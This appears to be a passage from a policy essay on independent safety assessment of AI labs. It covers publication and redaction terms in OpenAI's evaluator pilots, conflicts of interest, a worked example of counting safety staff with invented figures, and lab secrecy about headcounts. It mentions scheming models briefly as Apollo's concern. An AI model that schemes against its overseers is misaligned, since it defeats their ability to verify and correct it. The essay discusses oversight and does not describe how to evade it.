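Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an approved employee told Apollo that the team watching for misbehaviour had fallen from 20 people to 12, Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it or if Apollo found it in a document it was allowed to use. If OpenAI declined and Apollo had no such document, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but could not publish the numbers.

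The rule is partly justified, because one employee may be wrong about the size of a team, particularly after a reorganisation. But it also gives OpenAI a lot of control over any finding that depends on what people say.

OpenAI can also ask for redactions. Apollo's terms allow them for confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding makes OpenAI look bad. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can have non-public information removed, and Transluce cannot publish results about unreleased models. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will get the complete version. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles OpenAI released in September, which would also give labs time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

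#### Conflicts of interest

OpenAI's protocol has rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually limits how soon someone can move between an assessor and the company it assesses, because an evaluator who hopes to work for the company may judge it too leniently. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the compute and equipment. OpenAI also approves each participating Transluce employee and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Requiring approval is a reasonable precaution for people who will handle unreleased models, but it also lets a company keep out an evaluator it dislikes.

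Goodfire is less independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company OpenAI considered buying is still an unusual choice of auditor.

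#### How staffing could come into scope

Embedded assessors could examine staffing if a lab made a claim about it. OpenAI wants assessors to review its safety cases and check whether its teams followed the conditions in them. Some conditions depend on having enough people. For example, OpenAI expects staff to resolve its most serious monitoring alerts within 30 minutes. An assessor could check how many people are on call at night, how many alerts they get, and how often they miss the deadline.

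This would produce a number for only one function, and nearly all of that function's work is on future risks. To check more than that, outsiders would need a broader claim from the lab to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer, much as auditors do in other industries. Apollo is concerned with scheming models, but "at least 100 full-time equivalents here work on future risks" would be far easier to test than "our model does not scheme".

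### A worked example

Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, of whom 300 work on safety. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Group | Staff |
|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 60 |
| Testers of dangerous capabilities | 40 |
| Safeguards staff | 150 |
| Staff whose work serves both present harms and future risks | 50 |

One reasonable definition of future-risk staff includes only people whose main job is to reduce future risks. That gives 100 people (60 + 40), or 33% of the safety staff. Another includes everyone in a role meant to reduce future risks, even if the role also serves present users. That adds the 50 people in the last row, for a total of 150, or 50%. The lab could therefore accurately say that half its safety staff work on future risks, and a critic could just as accurately say that 2% of its employees do (100 of 5,000).

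The percentage depends just as much on who counts as safety staff. If the lab counted only technical researchers and testers and left out safeguards staff, as many surveys do, the first definition would give 67% (100 of 150). Outsiders can't tell which definition a lab has used from job advertisements, publication counts or company filings, but they could largely work it out from four kinds of internal record.

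**Time allocation** would divide mixed jobs by the time spent on present harms and future risks. Suppose alignment researchers spend 90% of their time on future risks, testers 100%, the mixed group 40%, and safeguards staff 10%, mostly on filters against weapons. Future risks would then take up 54 + 40 + 20 + 15 = 129 full-time equivalents, or 43% of the safety staff. Few researchers fill in timesheets, but the lab could ask everyone to record one ordinary week each quarter.

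**Reporting lines** would show who sets each person's tasks, pay and promotion, and so how independent the 40 testers are of the executive who launches the model. An organisation chart with dates would also settle disputes such as whether OpenAI's Preparedness team still exists.

**Compute ledgers** could show a very different split from staff counts. If alignment experiments used 70% of the lab's safety compute and tests for dangerous capabilities used 15%, 85% of that compute would go to future risks, compared with 33% to 50% of the staff. Labs presumably keep such ledgers already, because chips are expensive and teams compete for them.

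**Authority to delay a release** determines how much difference safety staff can make. Forty testers who can hold back a model until it passes have more influence than forty who can only write a memo. A lab's written rule is some evidence of this authority, but a list of every delay safety staff requested, and the outcome of each request, would be better. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, and said it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of top executives.

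### Why the labs keep the numbers secret

AI companies usually defend secrecy by pointing to their competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence it could show.

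A detailed staff list could be sensitive for similar reasons. If a lab moved 20 people to a new training method, its rivals could guess that the method worked. Recruiters could use the names to hire people away, and spies could use them to find employees with access to valuable models. A lab may also keep quiet for less respectable reasons, such as embarrassment over a low staff count or concern that it would be expected to maintain a high one.

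These are good reasons to withhold names and methods, but weak reasons to withhold totals. If a lab disclosed that 100 people work on future risks and 150 on safeguards, a rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model. Microsoft published the number of people it had working on responsible AI in 2023, and OpenAI's total of about 200 safety staff came out in court. Neither company suffered any obvious damage. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring the largest online platforms to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language.

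Totals can still reveal too much when a team is very small. If a lab had only three specialists in biological weapons, an attacker might find that useful to know. The lab could combine the figures for small teams, round to the nearest ten, or publish six months late.

Public totals of safety staff would give labs a reason to relabel people. A lab under pressure over future risks could add "alignment" to the job titles of 50 engineers without changing their work. Labs would therefore need to publish their definitions with the totals and keep those definitions the same from year to year. An embedded assessor could then check the totals against payroll records and a sample of employees, and publish only whether the totals were accurate.
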